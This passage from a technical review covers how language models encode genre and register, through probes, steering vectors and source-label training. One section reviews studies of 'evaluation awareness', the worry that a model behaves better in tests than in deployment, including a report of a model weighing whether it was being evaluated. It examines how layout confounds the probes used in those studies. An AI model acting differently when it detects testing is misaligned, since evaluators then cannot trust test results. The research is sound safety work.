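| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 8.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 10.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The basic prompt, used for the first two columns, did not mention genre. A model had to infer the classes from the examples, and topic was sometimes a reasonable guess. This ambiguity seems to have caused most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.8-point loss, since adding only the word "genre" to the prompt recovered 6 of those points. GPT-4o had lost 21.6 points and recovered barely 1 with the same change.

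The detailed instructions listed features to use, such as formality, tone, sentence structure and purpose, and prohibited using topic or length. They recovered a third of GPT-4o's loss. Removing the list of genre features lowered GPT-4o's score from 76.0% to 72.8%, a little under half of that gain. Rewording the instructions changed the result by less than a point.

The models could therefore extract more information about genre from the same texts when the task was clearer. A probe learns its task only from labelled texts, not from instructions, so the choice of texts has to define the task as the detailed prompt does here.

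Roussinov and colleagues acknowledge that labels taken from sources can bring in superficial cues such as formatting. A later study found that formatting accounted for nearly all of the results from one kind of probe.

### Probes for "evaluation awareness"

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model with this ability might behave better in tests than elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news account of the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

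Several studies had trained linear probes to separate test prompts from real users' prompts and taken the probes' success as evidence of this ability. But questions from benchmarks (standard test sets) are a document type of their own. Many have a fixed template with lettered options, whereas users mostly write free-form text. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from layout with a two-by-two design:

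- **Test purpose, benchmark layout:** questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks.
- **Test purpose, free-form layout:** the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- **Ordinary use, free-form layout:** users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- **Ordinary use, benchmark layout:** ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

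The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so a probe could have used length to tell them apart. Devbunova sampled the ShareGPT messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, which left 1,076 of each. This should have made the comparison fair on length, at least for the standard probe.

 The probes read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token of each prompt.

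Devbunova trained a standard probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages, and a "paired" probe on all four groups. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogue openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
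| ShareGPT messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe behaved like the probe in the contracts and games example, with layout in place of topic. The result was almost the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

Register had almost no effect on the standard probe. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified about 0% of them as tests. When messages had both an academic tone and a benchmark layout, it classified 88–91% as tests.

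The rewriting also introduced a new cue. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of the first rewrites, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, this rose to 94–95%, which shows that the answers had been masking part of the layout effect.

The 94.5% may not be errors. They are counted as errors because the messages originally came from users. But few users write to a chatbot in four-option multiple choice, so an ideal reader who saw only the text would also conclude that it probably came from a test. The standard probe's result on the MuTual openings is open to the same doubt, since a single line of everyday conversation contains little sign that it came from a test.

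### Did paired training find the real signal?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying difference between testing and use. The probe's scores do show that layout no longer determines its answer, but its training and test prompts came from the same four groups, each with its own origin. It could have succeeded by learning to give one label to MuTual dialogues and human-written benchmark questions, and the other to ShareGPT messages and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. The MuTual openings were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the standard contrast.

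Another of the study's results supports this doubt. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections written to test models' safety, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. These requests look much like what a malicious user might type, so the model may have had no way to tell they were tests. Still, one might expect a probe that had learned a general signal of testing to catch a few. Testing the paired probe on new benchmarks and new user messages in matching layouts would be more informative.

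Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared several ways of measuring evaluation awareness in 37 open models. They first asked the models to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. The best model had an AUC (the chance of ranking a test above a real-use transcript) of 0.714, compared with a human baseline of 0.819.

On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, the best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about the level of guessing. These scores came from the models' own answers, so the layout problem affects those as well as probes.

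Probes gave a different result on another dataset, a set of questions about whether a model is under its developers' oversight. Rewording the questions cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewording disrupted the model's answers but left its internal representation intact. That is plausible, but the reworded questions kept their subject matter, so the probe could have been detecting topic in both versions. Unlike the two-by-two design, this experiment did not vary topic or layout independently of purpose.

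They then correlated six measures of evaluation awareness across models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant: models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (−0.79). Recognising transcripts was nearly unrelated to performance on the two-by-two prompts (−0.18) and to the strength of the probe signal (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues argue that "evaluation awareness" covers at least three loosely connected things: an internal signal, a mostly format-driven tendency to recognise tests, and how easily rewording changes that tendency.

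The weak correlations are only limited evidence that the measures are unrelated. With 32 to 36 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach significance more than half the time. If most models are close to guessing on the two-by-two prompts, the differences between them are also largely noise, which can't correlate strongly with anything. The study does show that a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

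### Correct medical answers in four registers

Register can also confound probes for other properties. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on textbook prose to detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct, then tested them on other registers. If the direction for correctness is separate from register, the probes should work about as well on a patient's post as on a textbook.

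The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the abbreviated shorthand of clinical notes, and internet talk with fillers such as "tbh" and "lol". This produced 4,000 texts in which register varied while the medical content stayed the same. The researchers asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and probed the activation at the end of the question. They trained the probes on 400 questions and tested them on the other 100.

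On textbook prose, the probes had an average AUC of 0.775. The table shows how much they lost when one thing changed.

| Change from training to test | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other registers | 0.095 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection | 0.21 |

Clinical notes caused the largest register drop in all four models. With rewrites from a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, the average register drop was 0.079. When the researchers shuffled the correctness labels before training, AUC fell to 0.488, close to chance, so the probes' success was not due to a flaw in the procedure.

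Mishra and colleagues are generous in describing the correctness direction as largely robust to register. The textbook probes scored only 0.275 above chance (0.5), and the change of register removed about a third of that margin. The researchers also picked the best layer separately for each register, using the test texts. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

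### Do register and correctness share a direction?

The drop in AUC doesn't directly measure whether they do. Let *w* be the probe's direction, and suppose that switching register adds the same vector *c* to every activation. The probe's score then becomes

w · (h + c) = w · h + w · c

Every score moves by the same amount, w · c, so correct answers outrank incorrect ones as often as before and AUC stays the same, but the best cutoff changes. If correct answers score 2 and incorrect ones 0 in textbook prose, a cutoff of 1 separates them. If w · c is 3, the scores in the new register are 5 and 3, and every answer is above the old cutoff.

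Mishra and colleagues found that the probe's best cutoff was unstable across registers, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale for one model. This suggests that the probe's direction overlaps with register. The model's own representation of correctness may not, because training a probe only on textbook prose doesn't penalize it for using the register direction.

The drop in AUC must have another cause. Correct and incorrect answers may be closer together along *w* in other registers, or separated along a somewhat different direction. The models may also be worse at interpreting clinical shorthand, and therefore at identifying correct answers. Some evidence for this is that the models' own confidence in answering "Yes" also became less accurate outside textbook prose, where its AUC fell by 0.063.

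Training on all four registers raised AUC on the three non-textbook registers by 0.061 on average and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. But across all four registers, the mixed probe did no better than one trained on patients' language alone (0.729 against 0.728). If mixed training had isolated a correctness direction independent of register, the mixed probe should have had a clearer advantage.

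The rewrites might also exaggerate or simplify real registers, so the researchers tested the textbook probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. AUC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, similar to the scores on the machine-written patient texts. For the two smaller models it was 0.606 and 0.542.

The probes' performance fell most when the source changed. On MedMCQA, which has the same subject and four-option format as MedQA, they lost three-quarters of their advantage over chance. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers, AUC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how the exam writers devised the wrong answers, a property of the source that matching topics or rewriting the layout would not remove.

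## Changing the output by adding document-type directions

Researchers can make a language model's writing more academic, narrative or informal by adding a direction to its activations while it generates text. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that changing the activations changes the output. However, the method works much better for overall tone than for whole formats such as screenplays, and adding too much of the direction ruins the text. The model also may not use a direction that changes its style when it processes an ordinary document.

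### What an intervention adds to a probe

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so a probe can succeed at a layer where adding a direction has no effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma-2-2B on short completions such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," where the next word should be "Thursday". A logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer. But when Billa added the direction for one answer at early layers, on prompts with other answers, the probability of that answer didn't change. In a related demonstration, adding a direction for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

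### Two recipes for a steering vector

The simpler recipe subtracts class means, as in the opening section, and adds the result during generation:

v = mean of h over target texts − mean of h over contrast texts

h′ = h + λ · v

λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes away from the target. If a model represented the log-odds of a court opinion versus Reddit along *v*, steering would add a constant to them. In the worked example, "This argument is" gave log-odds of 1.06, or a 74% chance of a court opinion. Adding 2 to the log-odds would raise that chance to 95% without any new evidence in the text.

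The other recipe uses the direction *d* of one sparse-autoencoder feature:

x′ = x + λ · A · d

Here *x* is the activation and *A* is the feature's highest strength on a held-out set of texts. If *A* is 40, then on a token where the feature is off, λ = 0.25 adds 10 units of the feature and λ = 1 adds 40, the highest strength it reached on those texts. Setting λ = 15 adds 600 units, far outside the range that normally occurs in the model.

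### Intrinsic dimension and genre

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used the second recipe in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, a study that began with the question of how complex a shape a text's activations form.

A text of 300 tokens gives 300 activations at the model's last layer, which form a cloud of points. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move within it. A string has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even when it is tangled in three-dimensional space, and a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2. In a *d*-dimensional cloud, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵈ, which is 256 for *d* = 8 and about 1,450 for *d* = 10.5.

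The researchers mainly used a different estimate, based on the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. For *n* points, its length *L* grows as

L ∝ n^((d − 1)/d)

Doubling the number of points therefore makes the network 1.83 times as long in 8 dimensions and 1.87 times as long in 10.5. Because this difference is small, short texts give unstable estimates, and the researchers excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens. Most of the remaining texts had a dimension between 5 and 15, although each activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers.

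The average dimension varied with the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Average dimension | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | 7.5–8 | arXiv, PubMed |
| Encyclopedic and news | 8–9 | Wikipedia, CNN |
| Fiction, opinion and forums | 9–10.5 | Short stories, Reddit debates |

Pedashenko and colleagues give typical values of about 8, 9 and 10.5. The order was nearly the same with activations from Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa. The researchers conclude that scientific prose is comparatively simple for a language model to represent, while fiction needs more degrees of freedom.

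Vocabulary probably explains part of the difference. Scientific abstracts repeat their technical terms, and in Gemma the dimension fell as neighbouring sentences shared more content words (correlation −0.40). It rose with the variety of function words such as "the" and "because" (0.49). Shuffling the inner letters of every word, always in the same way for repeated words, raised Gemma's median dimension from 8.69 to 11.17, about the same change as going from science to fiction. A high dimension can therefore come from unusual spelling as well as from genre.

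### Amplifying academic and narrative features

Intrinsic dimension describes the shape of a whole cloud of points, so researchers cannot add it as a single vector. Pedashenko and colleagues instead looked for SAE features whose activity rose or fell with a text's intrinsic dimension. They used autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer on Gemma-2-2B and kept the features with the strongest correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.4 in absolute value. They compared each feature's activity across corpora, then amplified the feature while the model responded to prompts for abstracts, books, news, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles.

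| Layer and feature | Corpora where it is most active | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 5984 | arXiv and other scientific text | Academic framing, abstract nouns, enumerations |
| 16, 14485 | arXiv and other scientific text | Formal exposition in sections |
| 16, 15275 | Stories, debates, advice, reviews | Named characters, more plot |
| 16, 5228 | Stories, film reviews | Doubt and introspection |
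| 24, 15879 | arXiv | BBC-style news article |
| 25, 14085 | Stories, news, film reviews | Film outline with headings and character biographies |

In one example, the unsteered model wrote about a Ford Falcon with a fuel problem. Adding feature 14485 turned the text into a report that "identifies three primary causes" and lists them with "firstly, secondly, thirdly". Adding feature 15275 turned it into a story about John, a restorer with 30 years of experience who replaces the pump and still can't start the car. The topic stayed the same, as it should when a direction changes only style. Adding feature 5984 turned a plot summary into an analysis of the novel's "narrative structure".

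The researchers found that features at layer 16 changed local style, while those in the last two layers, 24 and 25, set the template for the whole text. When they amplified feature 15879 on a prompt about returning to education, the text opened with a quotation from someone unsure what to do with their life. It then gave context and statistics, followed by options for learners and a call to action.

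The vector may shape the whole article by changing only the first few words. Once the text opens with an anecdote and a quotation, the model generates the rest from that opening and continues it as a news article. This would explain how a vector added at such a late layer can have this effect, even though few or no layers remain for further computation. Researchers could check this by removing the vector after the first sentence. The layer comparison covers only a few features, all chosen for their correlation with intrinsic dimension, so it is weak evidence for a general division of labour.

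The evidence for these effects is a set of short interpretations and examples, which can't show how often each effect occurs. On a prompt about superconductivity, the text attributed to feature 5984 discusses a fuel pump and a pressure regulator. The examples for feature 6978 contain the same reassuring sentence under two unrelated prompts. These may be editing mistakes, but they make the examples less reliable as evidence that steering preserves the topic. Pedashenko and colleagues conclude that their features change intrinsic dimension causally. A change of style doesn't establish this, because it would require measuring the intrinsic dimension of the steered texts.

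Feature 15879 is most active on academic prose but makes the model write like a news site. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which raise the probability of certain words. For each feature, they listed the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes them. In Gemma-2, features in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, but few features scored high on both. The texts that activate a late feature may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will make the model write.

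### Stories and code: early experiments

Researchers had already used class means to steer document type in older models. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) wanted to steer stories towards a genre. A vector for "love" can be made by subtracting "hate", but fantasy has no opposite, so they subtracted the average activation over a sample of general training text instead.

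Subtracting the average over general text works because activations share a large common offset. If each activation is the sum of a genre part *f*, the offset *b* and noise, the average over many fantasy stories is roughly αf + b, where α is the average strength of the genre part. Subtracting the average over general text, which is roughly *b*, leaves roughly αf. Without this step, the average for every genre in GPT-2 XL pointed most strongly to the same five words, including "enormous" and "unthinkable". With it, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "magical", and the science-fiction vector to "humankind" and "interstellar".

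Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a fantasy, science-fiction or sports story and steered the continuation towards another genre. Words found only in the target genre's stories became more frequent, and words from the original genre became rarer. This measure can't separate genre from topic, and steering can change both. In a steered story from Llama-2 7B, a boy playing football came inside to report a strange creature in the garden, which turned out to be a magical fairy.

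van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from code. They averaged the last-token activations from 5,000 samples of code and 5,000 of other text, mostly from the Pile, and added the text average minus the code average. Then they measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right, relative to the unsteered model.

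At layer 15, one setting cut accuracy to 60% of its normal level on code and 80% on text. A weaker setting reduced accuracy by 10% on code and 3% on text. The effect was therefore more selective at the lower strength, where the loss on code was about 3.3 times the loss on text, compared with twice at the higher strength.

If the vector only raised the model's estimate that it was reading ordinary text, predictions should get worse for code and barely change for ordinary text. The 20% loss on text suggests that strong steering also disrupts other computations. The text samples may have included some code from Stack Overflow, but probably not enough to explain a loss that large. At the worse layers, vectors with the same entries in shuffled order did about as well as the real vectors, so the evidence that direction matters comes from the better layers. At layer 0, the real vector unexpectedly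 improved performance on code.

### Emotional tone and informal register

More recent experiments measure style more directly. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate the emotional intensity and comprehensibility of text from a Llama-3 model steered towards six emotions. They built the vectors from Reddit comments labelled by emotion, tried eight strengths from λ = 0 to 0.35, and collected over 7,000 ratings.

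A steering strength of about 0.15 made the target emotion stronger and kept the text comprehensible. Steering strength accounted for 62% of the relevant variation in ratings for disgust, 54% for fear and only 4% for surprise (partial eta squared, which sets aside variation from other sources). The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because there were 5,839 comments for surprise and fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear. All the comments came from Reddit, so the vectors couldn't succeed by separating one website from another. But emotional tone is only one part of register, and changing the emotion of a Reddit comment doesn't change its genre.

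Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT with a better control for vocabulary. They collected sentences that used the same word literally and as slang, such as "fire" for a blaze and for a good film. For English, Hebrew and Russian separately, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on the slang use than on the literal use. At layer 20, ten features appeared in the top 100 for all three languages. With shuffled slang labels, the average was 0.74 features.

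The researchers averaged the ten features' directions and added the average during generation. In six languages they had not used to find the features, the average formality score fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. The correlation between steering strength and formality was between −0.33 and −0.51 in all nine languages. When they steered the continuation of "In my opinion, the movie was", the Russian and Hebrew outputs used local slang instead of translated English slang. Random features didn't produce the same shifts.

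This is better evidence for a register direction than the story experiment provides, because the features could not work by detecting particular slang words. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses of "fire" still differ in meaning and emotion. With a correlation of −0.5, steering strength explains only a quarter of the variation in formality scores. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements correlated with human ratings at 0.62 in the four languages the researchers checked.

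### Some styles steer better than others

Adding the same vector at every token suits a property that runs through the whole text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this approach on 36 writing traits in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Formal and informal tone were among the ten most steerable traits in both models, while tweet style, screenplay, question-and-answer format and rhyme were among the ten least steerable.

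The pattern fits Biber and Conrad's distinction between register features, which recur throughout a text, and genre features, which occur at particular places. A rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, but the vector is added with equal strength throughout the text. Bullet points are an exception, since they steered well although they are a layout feature. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works better when a trait is already common in the models' own writing, as bullet points certainly are.

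The vectors came from answers to general questions, such as how to make good coffee, and were then used for summaries and emails, where many traits became weaker. Second-person narration and header-based structure transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. A vector that works on one kind of prompt may therefore fail on another.

The right strength is hard to set in every method. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "primary". It had no useful effect at medium strength, and at high strength it made the model write "school" repeatedly. In Kialy and colleagues' experiment, the text became much less fluent beyond a strength of 100. Pedashenko and colleagues saw repetitive or broken text at large values of λ, so for each feature they reported the largest value that kept the text coherent.

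Arad and colleagues found that SAE steering was two to three times as effective when they chose features by output score. But with Gemma-2-9B, their steering scored at most 0.55 on a benchmark where asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08.

### Predicting when a vector will work

A steering vector can work on average but fail on many inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the resulting vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work that found some concepts "anti-steerable",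 meaning the vector tends to produce the opposite of the intended effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on six models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (distance between class means)² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 2)

The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76. The intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations predicted steerability poorly. The researchers also created artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio was high in these when the difference of means pointed close to that direction.

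A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the vector captures genre. In the earlier example, every legal text is about contracts and every forum text is about games, with register at ±1 and topic at ±3. The class means differ by 2 in register and 6 in topic, so their squared distance is 40. If other variation contributes 10 to the variance of each class, the ratio is 40/20 = 2. If each class instead covers both topics equally, the squared distance falls to 4 and topic adds 9 to each variance, so the ratio is 4/38, or about 0.1. The mixed corpus gives a much lower ratio, but its vector changes only register, while the vector from the first corpus would change topic three times as much as register.

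Billa instead applies the model's final output weights to an intermediate activation, a technique known as the logit lens, and measures how often the correct next token ranks first. Across 24 sets of prompts, the highest rate at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa distinguishes between information that is absent, information that is present but not yet in a form the output weights can use, and information they can use directly. Simple difference-of-means steering works only in the last case.

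This rule may not carry over to style. On Billa's factual completions in Gemma-2-2B, the measure was zero through layer 15 and rose sharply only from about layer 18, but Pedashenko and colleagues report style changes from layer 16. Kialy and colleagues could steer formality from layer 9 of a 42-layer model. A style vector added at an early layer could work by changing what later layers compute, and reading the vector directly through the output weights would miss that effect. Billa also tested single-token answers, but academic prose has no single correct next token. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions, so their ratio also needs testing on genre.

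### Why a working direction may not be the model's own

Adding a vector to a model's activations can change its output through a pathway in the network that ordinary text never activates. So even if adding a direction reliably makes a model write like a court opinion, the model may not use that direction when it reads one.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen. The small network below applies the idea to genre. It computes three numbers, and its output is 2 × the second + the third. A higher output means more legal prose.

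| | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forum post | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Forum post after the intervention | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first number tracks genre perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second affects the output but is always zero on real text. The network uses the third to produce its output on real text. A probe along a direction that points equally along the first two numbers separates the two genres. If researchers move the forum post along this direction until its position matches the court opinion's, the first number rises from −1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1. The output then changes from −1 to 1, the value it has for a court opinion. But copying the first two numbers from the court opinion one by one would not change the output, because it doesn't depend on the first and the second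 is zero in both texts.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from that work in which changing one direction in the activations inside an MLP reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%. Replacing the entire activation at the same place had little effect (−8% on the same scale). The residual stream, where most steering takes place, may be less prone to this problem, but size can still cause problems there.

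Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B-IT that is active on names the model doesn't know. When earlier researchers added the feature's direction at about twice the activation's length, the model declined to answer nearly all questions about unfamiliar people and things. Che and Li instead set the feature to values it takes on real prompts, and the model's behaviour barely changed. The feature could control the model's answers, but it explained little of the model's normal behaviour.

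They propose tests that use only natural values. For genre, one test would copy a feature's value from a court opinion into a matched forum post (installation), and the other would copy the forum post's value into the court opinion (removal). Suppose the probability of "without" after "This argument is" is 0.30 in the court opinion and 0.02 in the forum post. If installation raises the forum post's probability to 0.09, it reproduces (0.09 − 0.02)/(0.30 − 0.02) = 25% of the difference. If removal lowers the court opinion's probability to 0.16, it eliminates (0.30 − 0.16)/(0.30 − 0.02) = 50% of the difference.

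The two percentages can differ greatly. For directions that separate known from unknown names, Che and Li found that installation was strong and removal weak in Llama 3.1 8B, and roughly the reverse in Gemma. A model may still use a direction when removal is weak, because other parts of the network may carry the same information, as with single context neurons in larger models.

Unrelated directions can also have similar effects. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for a chosen task had an effect of 0.54 in Qwen, but three vectors meant for something else had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so a comparison with random vectors alone would have made the result look specific to the task. In Llama, however, the task vector had an effect of 0.82, while the comparison vectors had effects of at most 0.09.

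Even when steering has a specific effect, more than one direction may produce it. If adding some vector *u* leaves the output unchanged, the steering vectors *v* and *v* + *u* may work equally well while pointing in quite different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found many such pairs in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accordingly treats steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of how the model produces the behaviour. The academic features in Gemma-2-2B still need to be tested by swapping their natural values between a paper and a story about the same subject and checking whether the model's next-word predictions change.

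## Source labels in training data and in prompts

An ordinary language model has to infer a document's source from the text. Developers can instead provide the source during training by placing a label, such as a web address, before each document. In experiments with small models, these labels cut the training data needed for a given benchmark score by 33–40% and made the models respond more strongly to some labels in prompts. Ordinary models also respond to labels in prompts, but much more when they write freely than when they answer multiple-choice questions.

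### From control codes to web addresses

Researchers call training with source labels "metadata conditioning." CTRL, a language model from 2019, was an early large example. Its developers put a "control code" in front of each training document, based on metadata such as the document's web address or the Reddit community where it appeared. Users could begin a prompt with a code to choose the kind of text CTRL would write.

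Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, adapted the idea to general-purpose models. Their method, MeCo (short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), has two stages. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its web domain, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The training loss covers only the document:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | label, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

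The model therefore learns to use the label but not to predict it. In the last 10% of training, called the cooldown, the documents have no labels, so that the finished model also works on text without them.

Without the cooldown, a model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when the questions had no label, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2% and the ordinary model scored 64.8%. The artificial-grammar models trained with labels also had trouble with short unlabelled prompts.

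With the cooldown, a MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters matched an ordinary model that had trained on half as much text again:

| Training | Tokens | Benchmark average | Perplexity on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary | 240 billion | 56.7% | 12.9 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7% | 13.3 |

This is the source of the claim that MeCo saves 33% of the data. The saving applies to the benchmark average but not to predicting unlabelled text, where the MeCo model was slightly worse than either ordinary model. Two of the ten benchmarks, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for 85% of the one-point gain, and scores fell on three others.

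Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of one ordinary run with different data, and the average score varied by only 0.1 points across the three versions. That probably understates the variation between full runs, because the versions shared the first 90% of training. Better evidence for MeCo is that it beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The comparisons covered four model sizes and three collections of web text.

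### Scrambled addresses

A label can lower the training loss only by adding information that the text so far doesn't contain. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this as a difference between two uncertainties:

I(next text; label | text so far) = H(next text | text so far) − H(next text | text so far, label)

The label "court opinion" can help a language model a lot at the first word of a document, but hardly at all after a page of obvious legal prose.

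The information could come from the words in the address, since a model learns associations with words like "wikipedia" and "quiz" from other text. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing every domain with a random string, using the same string each time a site appeared. The benchmark average stayed at 56.7%. They conclude that the label works by grouping related documents.

The model may still learn what each group of documents is like. A random string that precedes thousands of encyclopedia articles can come to represent that encyclopedia as well as its real name does. The result shows only that the model doesn't need the real name to benefit from the label in training. Real names matter more when a user invents an address for a prompt, because a model trained on scrambled labels couldn't interpret a new one.

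The size of the groups that share a label also matters. Labels that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", lowered the average by about half a point. Short descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography" or "gaming forum", did about as well as addresses (56.6%). Gao and colleagues call these labels topics, but their instructions asked for the topic and the genre or source, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing the subject from that of knowing the document type.

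They suggest two possible reasons for the benefit. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may organise its knowledge better when the labels show which documents go together. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Addresses in the prompt

A user can put a real or invented web address in front of a prompt. Gao and colleagues tried this on the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model with the addresses of the trivia site Fact Monster and 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples.

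| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 43.2% | 69.6% |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% | 66.7% |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 70.7% |

The trivia address raised scores on all four benchmarks, and the 4chan address lowered them. Most of the 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA comes from the trivia address, since the 4chan address lowered the score by only 1.1 points.

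In a separate test, the MeCo model and an ordinary model received the same ten made-up web addresses, one for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%.

The ordinary model's 0.1 points and the MeCo model's 6.2 on CommonsenseQA are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The ordinary model was tested with five worked examples in each prompt, which already show what kind of text should follow, so an address has less to add. On CommonsenseQA with five examples, the made-up address raised the ordinary model's score by 1.3 points and the MeCo model's by 1.4. The study has no zero-shot result for an ordinary model with the trivia address, so its results don't establish how much of the 6.2 points depended on training with labels.

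The source label had a clearer effect when the models wrote freely. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model, with either nothing or "en.wikipedia.org" at the start, and scored them with an automatic detector of toxic comments. The address lowered toxicity in both models, more so in the MeCo model. Some of the change may be due to topic, since encyclopedia articles are rarely about subjects that provoke insults.

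### Why an ordinary model responds at all

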